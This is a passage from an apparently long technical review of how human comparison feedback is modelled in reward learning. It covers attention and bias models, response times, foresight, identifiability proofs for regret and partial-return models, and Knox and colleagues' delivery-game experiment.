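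Uneven attention can put options in the wrong order even when a majority answers each question correctly. Xing gives an example with three options, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Only the difference between B and C is easy to see. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 88 per cent prefer B to C. The log odds are about 0.4, 0.4 and 2. No set of scores can produce all three, because if A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2, A must lead C by 2.4. The algorithm fits the closest scores it can, and these rank B above A because B beats C so easily.

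Low attention also makes answers less informative. Suppose the true difference between two options is 1, and an algorithm must identify the better one with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. By Xing's formula, it needs at least 4 answers if β = 1 and at least 325 if β = 0.1.

To distinguish inattention from noise, researchers could make the relevant difference easier to see, for example by highlighting the barrier. A clear majority should then emerge if people had been missing a difference, but choices should stay near 50 per cent if the two options are nearly equal in value. Xing instead looked for inconsistent sets of log odds in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. No set of scores could account for about 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations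 with only random error (p = 0.008).

These real human data are weak evidence for the attention model in particular, because different people voted on different questions, and pooling them can produce the same inconsistency, as Xing acknowledges. The effect also weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The bar-judging data provide more direct evidence of a default. When people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, the log odds of choosing it rose by 0.91, almost as much as one level of real difference. But people may have looked longer at a bar because they were already leaning towards it.

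### Some questions invite mistakes

Attention may be low for one comparison and high for the next, but an algorithm cannot see which is which. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate it. The model reads the question, the two answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Each comparison then gets its own rationality parameter:

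β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a choice can be before the algorithm discounts it, and k sets how sharply β falls beyond that threshold. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 has a β of 0.95, while one with D = 0.8 has a β of 0.05 and hardly affects the result.

One example is the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. People read about a politically active philosophy graduate and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. Because D depends on the chosen answer, a person who answers correctly keeps a high β. Discounting the whole question would discount that person's answer too.

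Noise alone cannot make a majority choose the wrong answer, so the majority error in the Linda problem is evidence against a single β. Horter and colleagues tested their remedy without human judges. They took questions designed to provoke known biases and labelled the biased answer as the preferred one three times out of four. On the larger set of questions, a language model trained with a fixed β of 1 gave the right answer about 1.7 per cent of the time, and the other fixed values they tried did no better. This is expected, because changing β for every comparison at once has the same effect as rescaling the rewards. With a separate β for each comparison, the model was right 67.6 per cent of the time, up from 42.4 per cent before this training.

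The method depends on how well the language model recognises bias. For the 21 types of bias that it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points. For the four types where it did little better than guessing, accuracy improved by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used examples with known right answers to choose k and θ and to correct the language model's estimates, but questions about what people value have no known right answers.

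The formula also limits β to between 0 and 1, so it can give a biased answer zero weight but cannot count it as evidence for the opposite.

### What response times add

People usually take longer over close decisions. Psychologists describe this with drift-diffusion models, in which evidence builds up until it is strong enough for a decision. The evidence at time t is

E(t) = μt + B(t)

where the drift, μ, is the difference in reward between the two options, and B(t) is random movement. The person chooses one option when E reaches a barrier at a, or the other when it reaches −a. It follows that

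- the probability of choosing option 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−2aμ))
- the average decision time is (a/μ) × tanh(aμ), or a² if μ = 0

The first formula is the logistic rule with β = 2a. A cautious person sets the barrier high, waits for more evidence, and makes fewer mistakes. With a = 1, the formulas give the following results, with time in the model's own units:

| Difference in reward | Chooses the better option | Average decision time |
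|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 0.25 |

When the difference grows from 2 to 4, the choices hardly change but the decision time halves. Response times are therefore most useful when preferences are strong. If an option is chosen 50 times out of 50, the choices show that it is better but not by how much.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) estimates μ/a, the difference in reward divided by the person's caution, by scoring each choice as 1 or −1 and dividing the average choice by the average decision time. In the row for a difference of 2, the average choice is 0.964 and the average time is 0.482, which gives 2.

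This estimate goes wrong if the algorithm misjudges the average time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) introduces a loss function in which small errors about time have almost no effect on the estimated rewards. According to the paper's formulas, if the drift-diffusion model is correct and a = 1, an answer with its response time is as informative as about 1.8 answers without one when the difference is 1, and about 190 when the difference is 4. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the same idea to people whose preferences the algorithm has not encountered before. It proves that choices alone are not always enough to adapt to these people, and that adding response times can solve the problem.

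Real response times also depend on things other than preference, such as reading speed and the length of the answers. A three-second answer may be hasty for one person and hesitant for another. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore compare times only within a group, such as the answers of one person, and use only their order. In their tests, to perform as well as an algorithm that used choices alone, the method needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data. This advantage disappeared when they shuffled the times, so it came from the times.

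The main tests of these methods used simulated responses. Kaufmann and colleagues generated both choices and response times from formulas, and Sawarni and colleagues used synthetic and semi-synthetic data. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* comes closer to real behaviour by fitting the model to each participant in three human datasets, but it then simulated new answers from the fitted models.

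The basic link between response time and difficulty has better human evidence. In the bar-judging data, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap between their distances from it was largest. Xing calculates that a single choice carried almost no information about the size of this gap (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. A model that only adds noise to choices does not predict any link between response time and difficulty.

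Xing suggests that response times could also separate a near tie from a large difference that people fail to notice. The drift-diffusion formulas support this only in part. Consider three comparisons in which people choose the better option 55 per cent of the time:

- The options are nearly equal (μ = 0.1), and the person is careful (a = 1). The average time is about 1.
- The difference is large (μ = 1), but the person is hasty (a = 0.1). The average time is about 0.01.
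- The difference is large but hard to see, so that evidence builds up slowly (μ = 0.1), and the person is careful (a = 1). The average time is about 1.

We can use response times to identify people who judge hastily, but not to tell whether a difference between two options was hidden or the options were nearly tied. The experiment with the bars could not settle this because the bars' angles were fully visible.

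### How far ahead a judge looks

Partial return assumes that people ignore everything after a segment ends, and regret assumes that they foresee all of it. A judge might do something in between and look a fixed number of steps ahead. The following calculation is only an illustration, with no human data behind it. Let

score(σ) = Σr + V_h(end)

where V_h(end) is the most reward the walker could collect in the h steps after the segment ends.

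The two segments from the large grid both start three steps from the goal, and each step gives a reward of −1. The first segment ends one step from the goal and the second ends five steps from it. Both have a partial return of −2. A judge with h = 3 looks three steps ahead, and so expects a further −1 after the first segment, where the walker reaches the goal in one step, and −3 after the second, where the goal is more than three steps away. The scores are therefore −3 and −5, and the judge has an 88 per cent chance of preferring the first segment.

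The table shows the same calculation for other values of h and for a second pair of segments. Both segments in that pair start six steps from the goal, and one ends four steps away and the other eight. The percentages are the chances of preferring the segment that heads for the goal, with β = 1.

| Steps the judge looks ahead | Start three steps from the goal | Start six steps from the goal |
|---|---|---|
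| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 98% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 98% |

At h = 0, the score is the partial return. Once h is large enough to reach the goal from the end of either segment, the score gives the same predictions as the regret model. The partial return and regret models are therefore two ends of one scale, at least for segments that start in the same state and involve no chance. If the starting states differ, regret also depends on their values.

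Short foresight and noise can produce the same choices in a single comparison. A judge who uses regret with β = 0.5 would also choose the first segment 88 per cent of the time when the walker starts three steps from the goal. When the walker starts six steps away, this noisy judge would still choose it 88 per cent of the time, because the difference in regret is still 4, but the judge with h = 3 would choose it only 50 per cent of the time. Researchers could therefore estimate h by moving the same pair of segments further from the goal and finding where the preference disappears.

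There is little evidence from people. Christiano and colleagues' Enduro result suggests that judges look some way past the end of a clip, but it doesn't show how far. B-Pref, a set of tests for preference-learning algorithms, includes simulated judges that are short-sighted in a different sense, since they give more weight to the most recent part of a clip. Lindner and El-Assady point out that B-Pref does not draw on human data or on the psychology of bias.

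### Mistaken beliefs and people who are still learning

A judge who looks far enough ahead may still have false expectations. Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return allows for this, but puts no constraints on the judge's estimates, V_judge. A stricter model calculates V_judge as the value of the best behaviour under the rules the judge believes the environment follows, so a whole pattern of errors can be predicted from a single false belief.

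In the row of seven squares with treasure on the seventh, judges who think the row wraps around believe the first square is one step from the treasure, when it is six steps away. They also overrate the second square by three steps and the third by one, but they are right about the other four, whereas random mistakes would affect those squares too.

Another test is to correct the judge's false belief. Suppose the robot starts on the second square, and the judge compares a clip of one step left with a clip of two steps right. A judge who holds the false belief scores the clips −2 and −5, and so has a 95 per cent chance of preferring the step left. If the experimenter shows the judge that the row has walls, the scores become −7 and −5, and the model predicts that this chance will fall to 12 per cent. A model with only plain noise predicts no change. Dandekar and colleagues' driving study supports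 this kind of model, but it changed beliefs about a car's abilities, not about the rules of its environment.

Beliefs also change with experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about the preferences of someone who is still learning what works. Their example is a film viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. They consider two kinds of learner.

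The first kind of learner may learn in any way that makes its average loss per choice shrink towards zero. The observer can find out what this learner likes best by copying its latest choice. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer has no method guaranteed to recover the full reward function. For example, someone who ends up watching only thrillers reveals little about whether they prefer comedies to westerns.

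The second kind of learner follows the logistic rule, and its estimates of each option's value approach the truth. It still chooses worse options occasionally, at rates that depend on their values. Early mistakes matter less as the record grows, so the observer can recover the differences in reward, but only if β is known. For example, if β = 1 and the learner chooses one of two options 73 per cent of the time in the long run, the difference in value is 1.

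Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved these results about people's actions but did not test them on human data. For judges, the idea implies that errors should become rarer with practice, whereas a fixed β implies a constant error rate. An algorithm that gives a judge's first and thousandth answers equal weight would miss such an improvement.

### When a mistake is worth making

Attention, foresight and caution all take effort, and sometimes the effort is not worthwhile. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that researchers explain human thinking as the best use of limited time and computing power. The person uses the method of thinking that maximises

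expected benefit of the decision − cost of the thinking

Rational inattention has the same structure, except that it puts the price on information.

The judge in the large grid again serves only as an illustration of how this could determine foresight. Suppose the walker starts three steps from the goal, a correct answer is worth 4 to the judge, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the effort of looking ahead subtracts a fixed amount per step. If that amount is 0.1, the judge does best to look five steps ahead. At 0.4, three steps is best. At 0.6, the judge should not look ahead at all, because the first step or two reveal too little to justify the effort.

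This model determines the length of foresight, which should respond to incentives. If the cost is 0.6 and the reward for a correct answer doubles to 8, the best choice changes from no foresight to three steps, and the chance of a correct answer rises from 50 to 88 per cent. A model with a fixed β or a fixed h predicts that payment makes no difference. Horter and colleagues cite research in which people showed more bias under time pressure. This fits the general idea but does not show that judges of behaviour choose the best amount of thinking. They may be unable to, because to know whether looking three steps ahead is worthwhile, they must already have some idea of what it would reveal.

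### Can an error model explain anything?

Suppose 73 per cent of people prefer one segment to another, so the log odds are about 1. In Xing's model, the first segment could be better by 1 with full attention (β = 1), or better by 4 with attention of 0.25. It could also be worse by 1, with full attention and a default of 2 in its favour. Xing proves that some set of defaults will reconcile any values with any choices, so collecting more choices does not help identify the values.

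A critic could fairly say that a model this flexible explains nothing if the algorithm has to estimate both values and errors from the same choices, with no restriction on either. The objection is much weaker when something other than those choices fixes part of the model, as in the three models here, each of which could have failed. Bobu and colleagues measured the preference for going left in a separate group, so they could not adjust it to suit the result. Laidlaw and Dragan knew the goal of the game and predicted each action before using it to update the model. The false belief about the row of squares determines which squares the judge will overrate, and by how much.

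Reward learning seldom offers such advantages, because the reward is what researchers are trying to learn. Lindner and El-Assady say that attempts to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results. One practical option is to model a type of error in tasks where researchers know the reward, then apply the model to tasks where they do not. This assumes that people make the same kinds of mistake in both.

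An error model can also treat answers that people mean as mistakes. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model decides which choices to discount. They reply that they intervene only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. This is a good answer for the Linda problem, where one choice is logically wrong. But they also list a strong preference for immediate rewards among the biases that can distort feedback, and some people may simply care more about the present. Whether such a choice expresses a value or is a mistake depends on whether the person would still make it after careful thought, so a researcher would have to give them time to think and then ask again.

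## What theory says can be recovered from comparisons

How much an algorithm can learn from comparisons is partly a mathematical question. Suppose a judge answered every possible comparison, over and over, exactly as a preference model predicts. If those answers still did not determine which behaviour is best, more feedback from that judge would not help. Theorists have worked out when this happens and what goes wrong when the algorithm assumes the wrong model.

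### A test for preference models

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers generated by it would determine which behaviour is optimal. For a given task, true reward function and segment length, the model generates infinitely many answers for every pair of segments of that length. The reward functions that best fit these answers, assuming the same model, must all have the same optimal policies as the true reward function. This must hold for every task, reward function and segment length, so one counterexample shows that the model is not identifiable.

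The algorithm does not have to recover the exact reward function. In the three-by-three grid, rewards of −1 and −2 per step both make the shortest route best, so it would not matter which one the algorithm found. But the guarantee covers only the environment in which people made their judgements. Two reward functions can make the same routes best in this grid but different routes best once somebody adds a barrier.

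The regret model passes the test. The proof has four steps:

1. With unlimited answers, a reward function fits best only if it predicts the true probability of each answer for every pair of segments.
2. In the regret model, people choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, and they split evenly if the regrets are equal. The probabilities therefore rank all segments by regret.
3. Regret is never below zero, and it is zero only if every action in the segment is optimal. The segments at the top of the ranking are therefore exactly the optimal ones.
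4. Together, these segments contain every optimal action in every state. A policy is optimal if it uses only such actions, so the top of the ranking determines the optimal policies.

The walker can make four moves from each of eight squares in the grid, which gives 32 one-step segments. The twelve moves up or to the right that do not hit a wall have zero regret. An algorithm that identifies these twelve as tied for first place can work out every shortest route.

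The proof uses only the ranking, so it does not depend on the logistic rule. It holds whether or not judges make random errors, and even if the algorithm is not given the discount factor, γ.

### Where partial return fails

The partial return model fails the test, and Knox and colleagues give several counterexamples. One is the lottery that offers a choice between a safe reward of 0 and an even gamble between a win and −10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a judge who adds up rewards and never errs will prefer the winning clip to the safe one, and the safe clip to the losing one. We therefore cannot tell from the answers which action is better, though we could if the judge went by regret.

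Random errors solve this problem because their frequency depends on how much the two options differ in value. With β = 0.1, people choose the safe clip over the loss 73 per cent of the time. They choose the win over the safe clip 71 per cent of the time if the win is worth 9, and 75 per cent if it is worth 11. The gamble is worth taking if people choose the win over the safe clip more often than they choose the safe clip over the loss, so the algorithm can learn whether to take it from these frequencies, but not from error-free answers.

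Knox and colleagues connect this to the standard point in utility theory that deciding which gambles are worth taking requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, not just that it is better. They note that Skalse and colleagues, who also studied what partial return can identify, had the judge compare gambles rather than single outcomes.

Perfect answers can also be uninformative when every action has a certain outcome. Suppose a walker can leave a building directly, for a reward of −10, or in two steps through a side room. If each of those two steps has a reward of −4, the side room is better, with a total of −8. If each has a reward of −6, the total is −12 and the direct exit is better. But a judge who compares one-step clips will prefer either step through the side room to the direct exit in both cases, because −4 and −6 are both better than −10. Longer clips would solve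 this problem, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar one for any fixed length.

Random errors in the answers do not help recover the best policy when episodes can vary in length. Suppose we add 2 to the reward for every step in the grid, so that −1 becomes +1. The partial return of every two-step clip rises by 4. This leaves the difference between any two clips unchanged, and therefore the predicted answers too. But the walker now earns reward for every step, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

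This failure arises because the two clips have the same number of steps. If people compared the complete walks of four and six steps, changing the reward per step from −1 to 1 would change the returns from −4 and −6 to 4 and 6, and the model would predict the opposite preference. Researchers can get a similar effect with short clips by adding steps with a reward of 0 after the episode ends. A two-step clip that reaches the goal on its first step then contains one ordinary step, while other clips contain two. The clip that reaches the goal therefore has the higher score if each ordinary step has a reward of −1, and the lower score if the reward is 1. Without this correction, the partial return model performed very badly in Knox and colleagues' grid tasks. Other researchers often make all episodes the same length, which also avoids the problem.

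Comparisons of one-step clips also can't identify the discount factor, γ, if people judge the clips by partial return. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 now, or wait and collect 8 on the next step. Waiting is worth 7.2 if γ = 0.9 but only 4 if γ = 0.5, so the best choice depends on γ. The partial return of a one-step clip is just its immediate reward, which is 5, 0 or 8 whatever γ is. Regret does depend on γ, since taking the 5 has a regret of 2.2 if γ = 0.9, and waiting has a regret of 1 if γ = 0.5. This matters for language models because developers usually treat a whole response as a single step.

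### What the proofs assume

No real dataset contains every comparison infinitely often. The 32 one-step segments in the grid make 496 pairs. Ten-step segments have more than 8 million combinations of starting square and moves, which make about 35 trillion pairs. In practice, an algorithm has to generalise from a tiny fraction of the possible comparisons.

The assumption about the judge is more important. The proofs assume that the judge follows the model exactly and that the algorithm uses the same model, so they don't apply when the judge makes a consistent mistake, such as overlooking a barrier. The theorem about regret is therefore a normative result, which gives us a reason to want people to judge by regret but no reason to think that they do.

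### Why behaviour cannot separate values from errors

Each of these proofs specifies how the judge turns values into answers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an algorithm that has to learn this as well. The algorithm observes only a person's behaviour and must work out both their reward function and their "planner", the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the person's reasoning ability, biases and mistakes.

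Suppose a judge always picks the clip in which the walker heads for the goal. At least three explanations fit:

- The judge wants the walker to reach the goal and judges correctly.
- The judge wants the walker to stay away from the goal and always picks the wrong clip.
- The judge does not care and picks these clips out of habit.

All three predict the same answers, so more comparisons will not distinguish them. The logistic rule has the same ambiguity. With partial return, its predictions depend only on β multiplied by the difference in score, so a reward function with β = 1 makes the same predictions as its exact opposite with β = −1. Researchers avoid this by requiring β to be positive. This assumes that people usually choose what they prefer, which is sensible, but researchers cannot confirm it from the answers alone.

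Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A machine that makes no assumptions about the planner therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever the machine does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under at least one of these reward functions.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The explanation from habit consists of little more than this description, so it is about as simple as possible. The explanation in which the person has the opposite values and always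 errs is about as simple as the sensible one, because it adds little more than two minus signs.

They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the explanation from habit, partly because a full account of human bias needs a great deal of detail. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity would fail even if the conjecture were false, because the problem of opposite values does not depend on it.

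Poker is a more natural example. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens.

We could learn more by watching Alice when she knows what Bob holds. But to draw a conclusion, we would have to assume that she wants the same thing on both occasions and acts sensibly when she has the facts. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree in their judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that an algorithm cannot learn them from behaviour alone. It may still be possible to infer values, but some assumption has to come from a source other than behaviour.

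### How much we need to assume

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for modest assumptions that might be enough to learn people's biases from their behaviour. They describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work. But an algorithm that attributed the behaviour to a strong preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

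They first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough, because a person could consistently pursue the opposite of their values. They therefore also assume either that the person's behaviour is close to optimal, which rules out that possibility, or that the algorithm knows the person's reward function in some tasks and can learn the person's errors from those tasks.

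Shah and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, who moved around a grid with good and bad squares. A neural network learned to imitate how these people planned. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned imprecisely, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, even when the algorithm knew some of the rewards. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of human rationality would have done better. Better networks might change this result, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, a difficulty that better networks would not remove.

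A weaker assumption can be enough if the aim is only to find good actions. If a person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero with practice, an observer can copy the person's latest choice in each state. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's total loss then exceeds the person's by at most a fixed amount for each state.

### When mistakes help

In the lottery, random errors made a judge's answers more informative. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that the same can be true of systematic errors. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Each simulated person acted in small random tasks with 64 possible reward functions, and the researchers used an algorithm, given the exact bias, to infer that person's reward function.

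After observing 30 actions, the algorithm could make better inferences about people with seven of the eight kinds of irrationality than about a perfectly rational person, provided the bias had the right strength. The exception was a model in which each additional unit of gain or loss matters less to people, and losses may matter more than gains.

Irrationality can make a person's reward function easier to infer, because a rational person may behave the same way under many different reward functions. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues used four reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead did the same unless they cared enough about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. An algorithm needs ln 4 (about 1.39) nats of information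 to identify one of four equally likely reward functions. It gained 0.004 nats from the drivers who planned seven steps ahead and 0.70 from those who planned three.

These gains depend on the algorithm having a correct model of the bias. When it wrongly assumed that people were rational apart from random error, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one grid, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. An algorithm that assumes the person can see both will infer that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

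The algorithm does not need a perfect model to avoid this. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, it did better when it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed random error. It also did better than with random error when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, such as planning only a few steps ahead and heavily discounting the future. But it needed a precise model to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

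Chan and colleagues studied simulated people who chose actions, not real people who compared clips, but a similar mistake could occur with comparisons. A judge who looks only three steps past the end of each clip may have no preference between moving toward a distant goal and moving away from it. An algorithm that assumes the regret model would treat this lack of preference as evidence that the goal is not worth approaching.

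### When advantage passes for reward

Some wrong models do much less damage. In a later paper, Knox and colleagues ask what happens if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. Both models add up one number per step, the reward in the partial return model and the optimal advantage, A*, in the regret model. An algorithm that fits the partial return model to people's answers will therefore learn A* but treat it as a reward function.

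If the algorithm learns A* exactly, mistaking it for a reward function does not change which behaviour is best. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. If we use these values as rewards, the highest possible return is 0, and an agent can achieve it only by always acting optimally. Because the best future is always worth 0, the discount factor no longer matters, and the agent can choose the action with the highest advantage without planning ahead.

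In practice, the algorithm only estimates A*, and comparisons between clips of equal length do not reveal whether every estimate is too high or too low by the same amount. In the grid, a walker who bumps into the outer wall stays in place and has an advantage of −1. If every estimate is too high by 0.5, the bump scores −0.5 and the walker still has reason to head for the goal. If they are all too high by 1.5, the bump scores 0.5, and the walker can score more by bumping into the wall forever than by reaching the goal.

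More generally, the agent will never finish if a loop back to where it started has a positive total score. If every such loop has a negative score, it will always try to finish, even when continuing would be better. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid tasks, with simulated answers based on regret. They compared agents that treated the estimates as rewards with agents that chose the action with the highest estimate. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these, the sign of the best loop's score correctly predicted which would do better.

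These results may help explain why algorithms that assume partial return often work well even if people judge by regret. In another test, agents learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true rewards, because the estimates gave immediate feedback on whether an action was good. But the agent might still seek or avoid the end of an episode for no good reason. Adding steps with a reward of 0 after the end of an episode reduced the errors behind this problem but did not eliminate them. If people do judge by regret, it is simpler and safer to choose the action with the highest estimated advantage.

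### Another view of language-model training

Developers of language models may already do this without intending to. In the systems that Knox and colleagues discuss, including ChatGPT, people compare individual responses, and a model learns to score them. Developers treat the score as a reward and train the language model to produce high-scoring responses without considering later turns in the conversation, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0.

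That seems wrong for a conversation, where a clarifying question may be of little use in itself but lead to a much better answer in the next turn. If the score measures only immediate reward, training will undervalue such questions. But if people judge by regret, the score is an estimate of A*, which already accounts for how the question affects the rest of the conversation. Choosing the response with the highest score is then correct. This changes how developers should interpret the score, but they don't need to change their code.

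This interpretation makes the method more coherent, but it is not evidence that people judge responses this way. If they consider only how good a response looks in itself, the score will not account for how the response affects the rest of the conversation, and neither will the language model's behaviour. Knox and colleagues also point out that developers would need a different algorithm to learn a reward function for whole conversations, one that recalculates the best behaviour as its estimate of the reward function changes. This is hard to do with a large language model.

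Another option is contrastive preference learning (Hejna and colleagues, 2024), which does without a reward function. It assumes that people judge by regret and trains a policy directly on their comparisons, without a separate stage of reinforcement learning. The method still relies on judges to recognise optimal behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues used it to study what happens when judges are mistaken about what the agent can do.

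### The cost of misjudging the agent

In Dandekar and colleagues' belief-based model, the ideal belief about an agent is whichever one leads to the best policy after training. Suppose a judge's beliefs are ideal except that they make one action, in one state, seem better or worse than it should by an amount δ. Dandekar and colleagues prove that

return after training ≥ return with the ideal belief − δ / (1 − γ)

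Such an error matters only if it changes which action the judge prefers. When it does, the agent loses at most δ each time it reaches that state. Even if the agent reaches the state at every step, the discounted number of visits is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 2, that is 20 if γ = 0.9 and 200 if γ = 0.99. If γ = 1, as in the grid, there is no limit on the loss.

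The actual loss can be far smaller. At the junction, the agent earns 10 if it makes the next move well and loses 10 otherwise. The judge believes the agent will succeed 90 per cent of the time, but the ideal belief is 30 per cent. With γ = 0.9, the risky move that leads to the junction is worth 7.2 according to the judge and −3.6 according to the ideal belief, so δ is 10.8. The formula gives a maximum loss of 108, but an agent that takes the risky move instead of the safe one loses only 3.6, because it faces the choice once.

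The proof also requires one-step clips, answers without random error, and an agent that learns to follow every stated preference. Dandekar and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions in their seven-by-seven grid with cliffs, where simulated judges compared 100 random walks. The table shows the average return after training, by the share of moves the agent made at random and the share the judges assumed.

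| Random moves assumed by the judges | Agent makes none | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| **10%** | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| **30%** | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| **50%** | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs produced the best return in three of the four columns, though the lead was small when the agent made 30 per cent of its moves at random. But the agent that made 10 per cent of its moves at random did better with judges who assumed that it made none. Chance is unlikely to explain this exception, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals are only ±0.15 and ±0.17.

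This is consistent with the theorem, because the ideal belief need not be the most accurate one, but it complicates the advice to tell judges what an agent can really do. Returns were worse when judges assumed 10 per cent than when they assumed none, whatever the agent was like. This suggests that something other than a mismatch between the judges' beliefs and the agent's abilities made their answers harder for the training method to learn from.

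## Experiments in which participants are taught the reward

In a taught-reward experiment, researchers teach participants the scoring rules of a game, show them pairs of clips from it, and ask which clip in each pair is better. Because the researchers know the rules, they can work out what each preference model predicts for every pair and compare the predictions with the answers. This tests whether people follow a given model, which ordinary feedback does not settle because nobody can observe the values behind the answers. Theory can establish what an algorithm would learn from a judge who follows the model, but not whether people follow it.

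The main example is the delivery study that Knox and colleagues ran to compare the partial return and regret models.

### The delivery game

A van drives around a map of ten squares by ten, one square at a time, looking for its destination. The rewards are as follows:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination, which ends the episode | +50 |
| Hitting a sheep, which ends the episode | −50 |
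| Moving onto white road | −1 |
| Moving onto brick | −2 |
| Finding a coin on the square | +1 extra |
| Finding a roadblock on the square | −1 extra |

The van can collect the same coin repeatedly because coins stay in place, but a coin at best cancels the cost of the road. A van that tries to drive into a house or off the map stays where it is and still pays for the road. The best plan from every square is to go to the destination.

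Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. To avoid technical terms such as "reward" and "return", they gave all amounts in dollars and told participants that the van should make as much money as possible. Between instructions, participants drove the van around practice maps that each taught one or two rules. They finished with two episodes on the map used for the test clips.

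Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips in random order. A clip normally lasted three moves. Participants could choose the left clip, the right clip, "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. Everyone received $5 regardless of their answers.

Finally, participants answered a survey of seven questions about the rules. Of the 143 participants, Knox and colleagues excluded 58 for low scores on the survey. They excluded another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. This left 50 people, who had made 1,812 judgements about 1,245 different pairs.

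### Pairs on which the models disagree

A pair of clips is informative for this test only if one clip has the higher partial return and the other has the lower regret, because the two models then predict different choices. Many pairs don't meet this condition. For example, if one clip shows the van heading for its destination and the other shows it hitting a sheep, both models predict the same choice.

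Suppose the van is on white road, six steps from the destination, and there is a coin on the square behind it. The starting square is worth 45, because the best route has five steps with a reward of −1 each and a sixth with a reward of 50. In clip A, the van drives three squares towards the destination. In clip B, it reverses onto the coin, returns to its starting square, and reverses onto the coin again.

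| | Partial return | Value of the final square | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clip A** | −3 | 48 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |
| **Clip B** | −1 | 44 | 45 − (−1 + 44) = 2 |

With β = 1, the partial return model predicts that 88 per cent of people will choose clip B, and the regret model predicts that 88 per cent will choose clip A. A few dozen people's choices between these clips could show which prediction is more accurate.

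To find such pairs, Knox and colleagues listed every distinct three-move clip on the map and paired each with every other, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They sorted the pairs by the difference in partial return and by the difference in how much each clip changed the value of the van's position. They then sampled from chosen combinations of these two differences, including many in which the models favour different clips.

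This makes good use of each participant's time, but the two models would probably agree more often on clips of ordinary driving, so the average gap between them would be smaller than in this study.

### Do people look beyond the clip?

If people judge by partial return, they should give the same answer to two pairs with the same difference in partial return, regardless of where the van starts or stops.

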